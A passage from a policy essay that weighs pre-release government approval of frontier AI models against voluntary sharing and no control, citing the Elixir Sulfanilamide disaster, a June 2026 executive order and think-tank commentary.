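Supporters of approval can point to what happened when drug companies judged the safety of their own products. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before officials could retrieve the remaining supply.

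An approval rule also gives the developer a reason to help design good tests, because it has to produce evidence that persuades the regulator the model is safe before release. A developer that only has to give notice gains nothing by volunteering bad news.

*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator set specific requirements during training and that the developer plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. But it lists writing those requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges. Until researchers solve these two problems, officials might approve or refuse models without good grounds.

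Political support for compulsory testing is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for it in September 2026, along with a possible international oversight body. Compulsory testing would give officials access to models but would not by itself require developers to get their approval before a release.

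### Voluntary sharing

The best case for voluntary sharing is that officials can examine models now, while legislators argue about the rules. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sees the June order's classified benchmarks and closer cooperation with industry as foundations for more systematic oversight (collected in Rosen and O'Brien). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the order an important step, and Senator Ted Cruz saying it was now Congress's turn to deal with catastrophic risk.

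Chilukuri agreed that the voluntary arrangement could work but questioned how long it could last, because national security would depend on the goodwill of a few companies. The White House order doesn't specify what happens if a company and the government disagree about whether a model is covered. James Sanders, another CNAS researcher, warned that the order could encourage companies to use more of their models internally, because it covers only models planned for outside release.

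A voluntary system would face its hardest test if officials found a serious danger just before an important launch. A legal duty adds little if the developer would delay anyway, but if it would refuse, officials need the power to stop the launch, which the June order does not give them.

### No government control before release

Opponents of any pre-release control fear political abuse most. The James Madison Institute points to China, where it says a registration process became a licensing regime that lets the government veto products and control their output. The Center for American Progress shares some of this fear, saying it is easy to imagine the Trump administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

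Delays can also hurt defenders, because a model that helps criminals find security flaws also helps system owners repair them. If a review keeps such a model from the public for 30 days, a small hospital that isn't a trusted partner can't use it to fix its systems during that time. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could also slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

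Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the controls may even benefit large companies by entrenching their position. The June order does not define "trusted partners", and the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming one.

These are serious objections, but much of the recent American evidence for them comes from a system with no licensing law and no published criteria. By late June 2026, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A statute with public criteria, short deadlines and a right to go to court would leave less room for favouritism than the informal system.

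A better statute would still harm defenders by delaying their access to the model. Legislators could reduce that harm by giving hospitals, utilities and software companies the model during the review, but somebody would have to decide which ones qualified, and more people would have a dangerous model before officials had finished testing it.
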